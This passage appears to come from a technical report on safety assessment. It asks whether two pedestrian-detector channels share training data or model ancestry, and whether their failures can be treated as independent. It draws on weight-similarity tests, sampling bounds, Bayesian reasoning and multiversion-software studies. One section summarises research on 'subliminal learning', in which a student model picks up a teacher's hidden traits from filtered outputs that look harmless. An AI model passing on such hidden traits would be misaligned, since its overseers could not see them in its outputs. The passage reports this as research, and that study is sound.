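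Two channels that different teams trained from scratch on the same corpus, with the same labelling errors, would pass as unrelated. This is the right result for a developer trying to prove that someone copied its model, but it is a serious gap for a safety assessor.

A positive result doesn't prove that the models share weights either. Four sizes of Pythia model in the original series all correlate strongly with the same log because their developers trained the whole series on data in the same order. Models of different sizes cannot have inherited their weights from one another.

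The test also requires a log of the training order, which the manufacturer lacks if only the models survive. If it still had A's log, it could test whether B is a fine-tuned copy of A. To show that both started from the same backbone, it would need the backbone developer's log. Such logs can be more reliable than a model's documentation. The test indicated that pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use, had learned from training data with duplicates despite its name (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

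All of these experiments used language models. Detectors usually train on their images dozens of times, in a new order each time. When Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a small language model for ten passes, the orders of the last four or five generally left a detectable trace. The test might therefore work on detectors, but someone would have to try it.

### Comparing the weights

An investigator who can read both models' weights can test for a shared ancestor without a log. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the fact that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged. Random initialisation makes every order of the units equally likely.

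For two models with the same architecture, the test pairs each unit in a layer of one with a unit in the same layer of the other, making the units in each pair as similar as possible. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. If one descends from the other, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units. In a layer of five units, all five would line up by chance once in 120 times (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The layers of a large language model have thousands of units, so the p-values can be extremely small.

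Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs. One of the fine-tuned models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. A second version gives no exact p-values, but it works across different architectures and even when someone has reordered the units to disguise a copy. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

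Spectral signatures also withstand reordering. They use a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in each of its main directions. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply pairs of attention matrices so that reordering and rescaling cancel out. They then compare the products' largest singular values, which fine-tuning barely changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, descendants of Llama 2 7B scored between 0.89 and 0.98, including one cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. Two unrelated models scored 0.00 and 0.50.

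A middling score may not be evidence of shared ancestry. For an older signature, *modelDNA* (2026) gives typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs of models and above 0.9 for derived pairs.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also tested distilled students, which are new networks trained from random weights to imitate another model's outputs. Their score multiplies the weights leading into and out of each block of a network, removes a pattern that all trained networks of this type share, and compares the rest. For language models with 30 million parameters, the average scores were:

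| How the second model was made | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Rounding the original's weights | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning the original for one pass | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30 to 70% of its weights | 0.937 |
| Distilling it into a new network | 0.002 |
| Training independently | 0.003 |

The distilled students had learned from the original's outputs but looked no more like it than the independent models did. Two channels would also appear unrelated if they shared a teacher, or if they shared training data but started from different random weights. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same dataset from different random weights and got p-values between 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for unrelated models. Their definition counts such pairs as independent, and an assessor should remember this when a report calls two models "independent" based on their weights.

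Most of this evidence comes from language models. For pedestrian detectors, the manufacturer could start by comparing each channel with the public backbones its supplier might have downloaded. Developers often freeze a backbone's first layers during training, and frozen weights still match the public file exactly.

If nothing matches exactly, the manufacturer can calibrate a similarity score by training detectors with B's architecture from new random weights and comparing each with A. With 19 such detectors, an unrelated B would have at most a 5% chance of scoring higher than all of them. This assumes the new detectors are otherwise comparable to B. Thakur and Khoury's score also requires A and B to have the same depth and width.

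### Models that represent images alike

If comparing the weights shows no relationship, an investigator can still compare how the two models represent the same images, commonly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The investigator runs both models on a set of images and makes a table for each model showing the similarity between its internal representations of each pair of images. The investigator then subtracts the row and column averages from each table and treats each table as one long list of numbers. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two lists. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the images in the same way, even if the individual numbers in their representations differ.

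In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and varied the share of training items each pair had in common from zero to 100%. CKA rose with the overlap for nearly all the image classifiers and language models they tried.

CKA also rose when only the task became more similar, in an experiment where both classifiers learned from the same images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit. The tasks ranged from one classifier naming the shape and the other the digit, to both naming the shape, digit and colour. Mutual information, which here measures how closely CKA is tied to the overlap, was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for a shared task, and 0.747 when both varied together. The comparison is rough because the task experiment used a different set of images.

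Two pedestrian detectors perform the same task on similar scenes, so they will learn many of the same features even if they share no images. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work that found strong similarity between models trained on separate sets of faces. A high CKA between A and B is therefore poor evidence of shared data, and there is no established threshold for a high value.

Measures based on internal activations have similar trouble identifying ancestry. In a comparison in *Ghost in the Transformer*, one such method scored four descendants of Mistral 7B at 0.85 to 0.89 and an unrelated model at 0.83. For image encoders, *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that a calibrated form of CKA grouped models by architecture but could not reconstruct their family tree.

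Comparing outputs has the same problem. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied a published method to two Pythia models that had learned from nearly the same text in separate training runs. The two models' outputs had a similarity of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its fine-tuned version. This is a false positive for tracing ancestry, but an assessor may find it more useful than the correct answer because the two models did behave alike.

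Reference models with known training data make such comparisons easier to interpret. In *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) fine-tuned 100 copies of a language model, half of them on data that included questions about politics. A classifier learned to distinguish the two halves using only their answers, and did better when the test questions were about politics. The manufacturer could train detectors with and without a suspected public dataset and see which group B resembles, although it would again have to substitute other images for the rest of B's training data.

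### Traits hidden in a teacher's output

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in its output. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then often names cats as its favourite animal.

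In a similar experiment, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that students named a cat in 42% of answers about an animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model. When the teacher was told to hate cats, the figure was still 39%, so the students had mainly picked up the topic. Abilities can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more accurate teacher.

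Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer. The effect should therefore be strongest when a supplier uses a teacher built on the same base model as its own channel.

Different starting weights weaken subliminal learning but don't rule it out. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights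 and data order, 19% showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is in practice. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the weights, but not when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student with a different system prompt from the training one. Tang and colleagues observed it with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

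The effect can also change how a model represents images. Amjith and colleagues trained students of a vision-language model on only numbers, leaving the image encoder unchanged. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated photographs moved towards the teacher's topic. For animals and colours, the average shift was about 5% of the distance between images of that topic and other images.

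None of these experiments involved pedestrian detectors. For two detectors trained on a teacher's boxes, the teacher's ordinary labelling mistakes are probably a bigger concern, and they are easier to test for. The manufacturer can run a suspected teacher on new street images, have people mark the pedestrians it misses, and count how many of them each channel also misses. As in the earlier test on people whom A's annotators overlooked, it also needs counts from comparison detectors, which for this test should be trained on human labels. If A and B both miss many more of these pedestrians than the comparison detectors do, they may have learned from that teacher or from one that misses the same kinds of pedestrians.

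## What a search that finds nothing can rule out

Suppose the manufacturer searches for shared training data, finds none, and wants to claim in its safety argument that the two channels share none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticised the same inference in medicine. One of their examples, a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, enrolled 100 patients although a reported calculation called for 1,800. It therefore had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that would have mattered to doctors. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points between the cure rates. Altman and Bland want researchers to quantify the effect and its uncertainty instead. An investigator who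 finds no overlap can similarly calculate how much the search could have missed.

### The rule of three

Say that channel B's corpus of one million images has turned up after all. The supplier lets an auditor draw 3,000 of them at random and look for each one in channel A's corpus, and the auditor finds no match. If a fraction p of B's images also occur in A, a randomly drawn image has a probability of 1 − p of not being shared, and n such images are all unshared with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

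(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small. For a sample of 3,000 images, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 of B's million images. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They give it for samples of more than 30.

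The 95% means that if the overlap were 0.1% or more, a sample of this size would contain at least one shared image at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the overlap is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how likely sharing was before the search.

The rule assumes that the auditor draws single images from the whole corpus. An auditor might instead pick 60 recording drives and check 50 frames from each. If the supplier copied footage in whole drives, those 3,000 frames provide little more information than 60 single draws, and the bound is about 5%.

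A bound of 1,000 images may also be too loose. In the earlier attribution example, 500 images with overlooked pedestrians were enough to make channel A miss a man behind a van. If B's corpus contained the same 500, a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them 22% of the time. Vets have a similar problem when they try to show that a region is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that vets first choose a "design prevalence", the level of infection the survey must be able to detect. They can also test high-risk animals more heavily. The auditor could do the same by sampling images of half-hidden people. If B has 20,000 of these and the 500 shared images are among them, 120 random draws from that group have a 95% chance of including at least one shared image.

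### Items that nobody examined

Now suppose that 40% of B's corpus is lost and the auditor draws the 3,000 images from what remains. The bound of 0.1% applies only to the surviving 600,000 images. All 400,000 lost images could have come from A, so the worst case for the whole corpus is about 40%. Sampling more of the surviving images would hardly lower that figure.

The auditor can extend the bound to all of B only with evidence about how the images were lost. If a storage system had scattered the files over ten disks at random and four disks failed, the surviving files would be a random sample of the whole, so the bound would apply to all of B. But if the supplier deleted a folder of third-party images when a licence expired, the missing images are where one would expect to find shared data. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study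 of a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, cautiously excludes unsampled areas from its calculations and limits its results to the rest.

### Items altered beyond the search's reach

A search with a recall of r finds only a fraction r of the shared images in the sample. Meletis and colleagues give the corresponding formula for animals and an imperfect test:

P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − pr)^n

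Setting this to 95% gives p ≈ 3/(nr). With a recall of 70%, the bound for 3,000 images rises from 0.1% to 0.14%.

| Images sampled, with no match | Recall | Share of B's corpus lost | Upper bound on overlap | Images out of B's million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | none | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 70% | none | 0.14% | about 1,430 |
| 30,000 | 70% | none | 0.014% | about 143 |
| 3,000 | 70% | 40% | 40.1% | about 401,000 |
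| 30,000 | 70% | 40% | 40.0% | about 400,000 |

The correction is small because it treats every shared image as having the same 70% chance of detection. But if the search misses mirrored images and the supplier mirrored everything it took from A, recall for those images is zero and the formula gives no bound. Cattle testing has a similar problem. Calves infected in the womb with bovine viral diarrhoea can become lifelong carriers, but no current test detects the infection before birth, so testing more cows would not reveal these calves.

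The auditor should therefore state what kind of copy the search could find. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, for an experiment that required documents the language model OLMo 2 had never seen. They searched all of the model's public training data, about nine terabytes, and discarded 156 candidate documents that overlapped with it. Their search detects word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words, and they acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

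### Tests with low power

When only B's model survives, the negative result comes from a membership test. These tests often have low power because training on a single item changes a model very little. Banaei and colleagues show that such a test can come back negative even when training has left a measurable trace. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training after inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the developer's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

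For new documents inserted once, the comparison ranked the inserted document above its partner in 85% of pairs. But membership tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Even with the nearly identical model as a reference, which no outside investigator would have, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate.

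Pooling helped a lot. A paired test needed only 13 pairs for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate, or 87 pairs when the reference was a copy of the model saved before this training stage. Altman and Bland describe the same effect in trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials were significant on their own, and the 19 "negative" trials helped delay recognition that the treatment worked. Together, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

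### A unit that is too narrow

A complete and accurate search can also find nothing because it looks for the wrong thing. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines the common rule that a text counts as part of the training data if the two share a run of n tokens. The researchers trained models to complete six chosen texts word for word, although a search for shared runs would have found none of the six in the training data.

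The pedestrian detectors' training sets could share no files and still cover the same streets, as the geographic overlap in NAVSIM showed, or have been labelled by the same contractor. Checking more files would not rule out either overlap, so the auditor has to state in the result whether the search compared files, streets or contractors.

### How far a negative result should lower suspicion

The rule of three limits the amount of sharing but gives no probability that there was none. For that, the investigator needs a prior probability, an estimate of how likely sharing was before the test. Suppose the investigator considers sharing as likely as not, and uses a test with a power of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05. If the channels share data, the test comes out negative with probability 0.4. If they don't, it does so with probability 0.95. By Bayes' theorem,

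P(sharing | negative) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The negative result lowers the probability of sharing from 50% to about 30%, which is still far too high to claim independence. The next table shows the effect of other tests and of a higher prior. A higher prior may be realistic if both suppliers needed street scenes and only a few large public collections existed.

| Power | False positive rate | Probability of sharing after a negative result, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
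|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 1% | 49% | 80% |
| 60% | 5% | 30% | 63% |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% | 4% |

The first row uses the error rates for a single document in the OLMo 2 experiment, where a negative result is worth almost nothing.

Power also depends on how much data the channels would share. If the auditor samples 3,000 of B's images with a recall of 70%, the search is practically certain to detect 20,000 shared images, but has a 65% chance of detecting 500 and a 10% chance of detecting 50. Suppose the auditor starts from even odds in each case and checks every match by eye, so that false positives are negligible. A negative result then all but rules out 20,000 shared images, but it lowers the probability of 500 to 26% and of 50 only to 47%. A single figure for "the probability of sharing" would not show these differences.

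*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the prior. It argues against relying on the 95% bound as a seemingly conservative way to avoid priors, because such bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations. For example, an assessor who treated the bounds as estimates would rate a supplier who allowed 300 samples ten times worse than one who allowed 3,000, though neither search found anything. However, the prior for channel B is a judgement, and the manufacturer has an interest in a low one, so it is safer to show the result for several priors, as in the table.

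### Several negative results

A negative result from a test with a power of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.05 multiplies the odds of sharing by 0.4/0.95, or 0.42. Three such results would reduce even odds to a probability of about 7%, but only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that when the channels do share data, one test's failure to detect it makes the others no more likely to fail. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call this a strong assumption for medical tests.

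Two searches can miss the same sharing for the same reason. The probability that both miss it has the form of the earlier formula for two channels failing together:

P(both miss) = (1 − power₁)(1 − power₂) + covariance

If each search has a power of 0.6 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss the shared data is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.28. When the first search has missed the data, the second also misses it 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the misses were independent, so its power in these cases falls from 60% to 30%. The table assumes even prior odds and the same correlation between false alarms.

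| Correlation between the two searches | Probability that both miss existing sharing | Probability of sharing after two negative results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% |

In the last row, the second search adds nothing.

Positive correlation is likely when the methods are alike. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on animal diagnostics, notes that similar testing principles tend to produce the same wrong results. File hashes and MinHash both miss a translated document. Membership tests based on the loss will all work less well if the supplier took steps against overfitting. Searches of the same incomplete backup all miss the same lost images, even when their methods differ.

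When searching a corpus, the investigator can use planted copies to measure the dependence between the searches' misses. Suppose two searches each miss 60 of 500 planted copies. If their misses were independent, about seven copies would escape both, and the combined recall would be almost 99%. If 45 escape both, the combined recall is 91%, barely better than the 88% of either search alone. The bound should use the measured combined recall as r.

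### When finding nothing is good evidence

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too strong if taken literally. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces its earliest known use to an 1895 dispute about how foreign boulders had reached England. One writer argued that no glacier had brought them, because there was no moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. A geologist replied with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence that the sea had not once covered the land, because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly any had turned up.

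Bell's argument fits the philosopher Elliott Sober's analysis, which Brewer summarises. On that analysis, failing to find evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis if the evidence would very probably have turned up were the hypothesis true. Otherwise, it counts only slightly. Brewer thinks this undervalues weak cases, because provisionally treating an absence as real can prompt geologists to ask whether the traces would have survived. An assessor can accept that as a reason to investigate how B's backup was made, but not as a reason to rely on the channels being independent.

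Virologists had a case like Bell's when several groups looked for a virus called XMRV in people with chronic fatigue syndrome. One group tested properly blinded samples and titled its paper "Absence of evidence", but *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* describes the group's result as "firm evidence of absence".

The manufacturer could reach a similar position if both corpora survived in full and training logs tied them to the two models. It could then compare all of B's images with all of A's, which removes the sampling error. Suppose the search finds 92% of planted copies and no other matches. If its misses are independent, the probability that it misses both of two shared images is 0.08², or 0.6%, so finding nothing would practically rule out a shared batch of any size. As before, a single kind of edit could still hide every shared image from the search. If the supplier's preprocessing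 scripts survive, the manufacturer can apply them to the planted copies and measure recall on the edits actually used. A negative result would then be good evidence that the channels share no images, though they could still fail together for other reasons.

Showing that there was no sharing is much harder with only the models. As Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. A test to support "no sharing" has to assume that there was sharing and try to reject that assumption, as vets do when they assume that a disease is present at the design prevalence.

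*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a test for language models, called PRISM. The investigator takes a reference model known not to have trained on the suspect dataset, then trains a copy of it both on that dataset and to imitate the model under investigation. The investigator uses each of the three models to rank the documents by the probabilities it assigns to their least predictable words. If the ranking from the model under investigation is closer to the original reference model's than to the copy's, under PRISM this counts as evidence that the model under investigation did not train on the dataset.

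The test correctly ruled out eight datasets as training data for four models, with p-values of at most 0.0002. It did not rule them out for a fifth model, which had trained on all eight. Shetty and colleagues also tried an existing dataset-inference test on the fifth model with five datasets. It failed to detect three of them, so its negative results would have been misleading.

However, PRISM can wrongly clear a model that did use a dataset, which is the more dangerous error. Its good results came from reference models with at least 410 million parameters. With a 160-million-parameter reference model, the test wrongly cleared the fifth model of using three of the four datasets tried, at the usual 5% threshold. The method also assumes that a developer used all of a dataset or none of it, so it cannot rule out that channel B's supplier took 2% of A's data.

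## Why separate data does not make failures independent

Even if a complete search shows that the two pedestrian detectors share no training images, the manufacturer cannot multiply their miss rates. It would also have to show that detectors trained on separate data fail independently, and research on ordinary software suggests that they usually don't.

### Easy and hard inputs

By the 1980s, some engineers were trying to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained that such versions tend to fail together, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

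Imagine all the detectors that competent suppliers might have trained for the vehicle, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss pedestrian x. For a man in a bright coat on an empty road, θ may be zero. For the woman between the parked vans, it may be 0.4. If two suppliers work separately, their detectors are like two random draws from this collection, so both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all pedestrians gives

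P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ, the miss rate of a typical detector. The second step holds because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Since a variance is never negative, joint misses are at least as frequent as p². They are exactly that frequent only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect, and Eckhardt and Lee think that such uniformity is unlikely in most applications.

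Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect. Detectors A and B each have a 10% chance of missing a hard pedestrian, independently of each other, and never miss anyone else. Each detector's miss rate p is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, and the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million that independence across all pedestrians would give, and it corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.1 in the joint failure formula. The detectors share only the task, but when A misses someone, that person must be hard to detect, so B's chance of missing the same person rises from 0.1% to 10%.

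The result depends on how concentrated the misses are. In every row below, each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

| Share of pedestrians who are hard | Chance that a detector misses a hard one | Both miss, per million pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 500 |

A well-tested detector probably resembles the lower rows, because its developer will already have fixed most of the failures on ordinary pedestrians.

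The formula describes the average pair of detectors. A particular pair might miss different people, but the manufacturer would have to show that they do.

Extra channels also help less than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input made more than 10% of the possible versions fail. It took 17 versions to bring the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicted five. If more than half of the possible versions fail on an input, adding voters makes the majority more likely to fail on it.

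### Deliberately different channels

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that have to work in different ways, not just separately. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and averaging θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) over all inputs gives

P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative, so two deliberately different channels can in theory fail together less often than independent ones. If A misses only people in the dark and B misses only people in glare, they never miss the same person. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for redundant hardware whose failure probability varies with operating conditions.

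The benefit shrinks quickly if the same pedestrians are hard for both channels. In the earlier example, 1% of pedestrians are hard for each channel, which has a 10% chance of missing each of them. If half of the pedestrians who are hard for A are also hard for B, the channels miss the same 50 pedestrians per million. That falls to one per million only if at most 1% of A's hard cases are also hard for B.

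Industry is divided on whether diverse software is worth the effort. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) lists the Airbus A320's flight-control software as an example of forced diversity. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

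Collecting different images is a weak form of diversity. Two camera detectors trained on different footage still have to operate in the same darkness. If their suppliers also filmed similar streets and trained similar networks, θ_A and θ_B will probably be much alike. A radar and a camera are more likely to have different hard cases.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities write the same program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared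 the results with those of a reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two cases.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One specification required students to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between such points can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students had not copied from each other, so a search for shared code could not have explained the fault. The shared faults did not come from a common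 teacher either, since the ones Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities.

Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove one-off mistakes more readily than shared ones, which tend to involve subtle parts of the problem. They also warn that their result may not extend to other applications. Students wrote the programs, which were at most about 1,000 lines long. Littlewood and colleagues report that redundancy still helped on average. Voting groups of three, drawn from the 27 programs, were about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

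### Neural networks with separate training data

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural networks in 2021. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same architecture and the same method of choosing starting weights, and repeated each combination ten times.

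| What the two networks shared | ρ, EMNIST | Accuracy, EMNIST | ρ, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, architecture and starting method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Images only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Using separate images clearly lowered the correlation, while the other two changes made almost no difference. But the change in architecture was small, adding only one layer to one of the networks. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* compares more varied methods on CIFAR-10 and reports that the errors of convolutional networks (the type in the table) correlated only weakly with those of decision-tree methods and logistic regression.

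Even with separate images, the errors were far from independent, and a fall in accuracy cancelled the benefit of the lower correlation. Applying the joint failure formula to the table's figures shows that both EMNIST networks are wrong on about 6.5% of letters, whether or not they share images. On CIFAR-10, the joint failure rate rises from about 22% to 26% with separate images. The fall in accuracy is puzzling because, according to the paper, every network was trained on half of the images to keep the comparison fair. If the networks with separate images had less data, their extra errors may explain part of the drop in correlation.

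Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty were the only link between the failures, and uncertainty measured difficulty well, the correlation within each group would be close to zero. But for networks that shared none of the three features, the correlation in the most uncertain group was 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR-10. In the most confident group it was almost 1, so when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. Mislabeled test images could produce this pattern, because two networks that both classified such an image correctly would both be counted as wrong.

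They then tried to remove the correlation during training by penalising each network for favouring the other's wrong answers. A very strong penalty brought the correlation on EMNIST below 0.3, but accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. The two networks performed best together at a correlation of around 0.5.

The average correlation was lower, about 0.25, when five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the task was different and these networks were right only 70 to 82% of the time. All of these classifiers also fail far more often than a usable pedestrian detector, so the same correlations may not hold at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

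### Shared errors in current models

The most recent measurements come from language models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, to judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activations, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second method, it was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

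Diversity made so little difference partly because these models are often wrong, so they would accept many of the same false claims by chance. Two good detectors would rarely miss the same case by chance. If each missed 1 in 1,000, nearly all their joint misses would come from the correlation, and lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce joint misses from about 360 to 260 per million. That is a worthwhile improvement, but still far above the one per million expected if the detectors failed independently.

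Better models may not solve the problem, because their errors can be fewer but more correlated. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kim, Goel and their colleagues (2025) that found language models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, found a pattern much like the one Eckhardt and Lee described. They gave 15 models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and each model answered each question about 350 times. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors scattered independently around its average error on that question. But that average error varied so much between questions that it accounted for about 91% of the total variance in a typical model. Combining 30 answers therefore reduced the error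 by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

Different models also made similar mistakes. Their average errors on the questions had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed a general tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Similar training text could explain the shared mistakes, and so could errors in the answer key or the way people wrote the questions. The answer key is probably not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' common error by only about 5%.

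### Causes that leave no shared items

Some common causes affect what both corpora contain or how their labels are drawn, even when the corpora share no images. A search for shared items cannot find these causes, however well it works.

A labelling guideline is one example. Suppose both suppliers tell their annotators to draw a box only if at least a third of the person is visible. Even if the annotators follow the rule perfectly, both detectors learn to ignore someone whose head is just showing above a parked car. If this applies to 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and both detectors miss all of them, it adds 100 joint misses per million pedestrians. These are only a tenth of the misses of a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, so the suppliers might not notice anything unusual. They could end up with the same rule without working together, by copying it from a public dataset or accepting the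 standard instructions of the same labelling vendor.

Shared labeling conventions can have the same effect. If both suppliers label a person on an e-scooter as a "rider", and the braking function responds only to the class "pedestrian", neither channel will trigger braking for that person.

Both corpora can also lack the same scenes. Test drivers mostly work by day, and companies tend to send them to cities where the companies already have permits and garages. Two suppliers might each collect a million original images with almost no people walking in snow. Comparing the dates, places and weather in the two corpora can reveal such a gap, which a search for matching images would miss.

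Shared guidelines are a particular problem because they can also affect the test. If the assessor's test images follow the same one-third rule, the person behind the car has no box in those images either. Overlooking that person then doesn't count as a miss for either detector, so the measured error correlation omits the failures that the guideline caused. Detecting this requires comparing the written guidelines or relabeling some test images under a stricter rule.

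### The data needed to demonstrate a low correlation

With so many possible causes, it would be simpler to measure the error correlation directly, but as noted earlier, this takes about as much data as testing the whole vehicle. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N encounters has a standard error of about 1/√N. To show with 95% confidence that ρ is no larger than p, the manufacturer needs

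1.645/√N ≤ p, so N ≥ 2.7/p²

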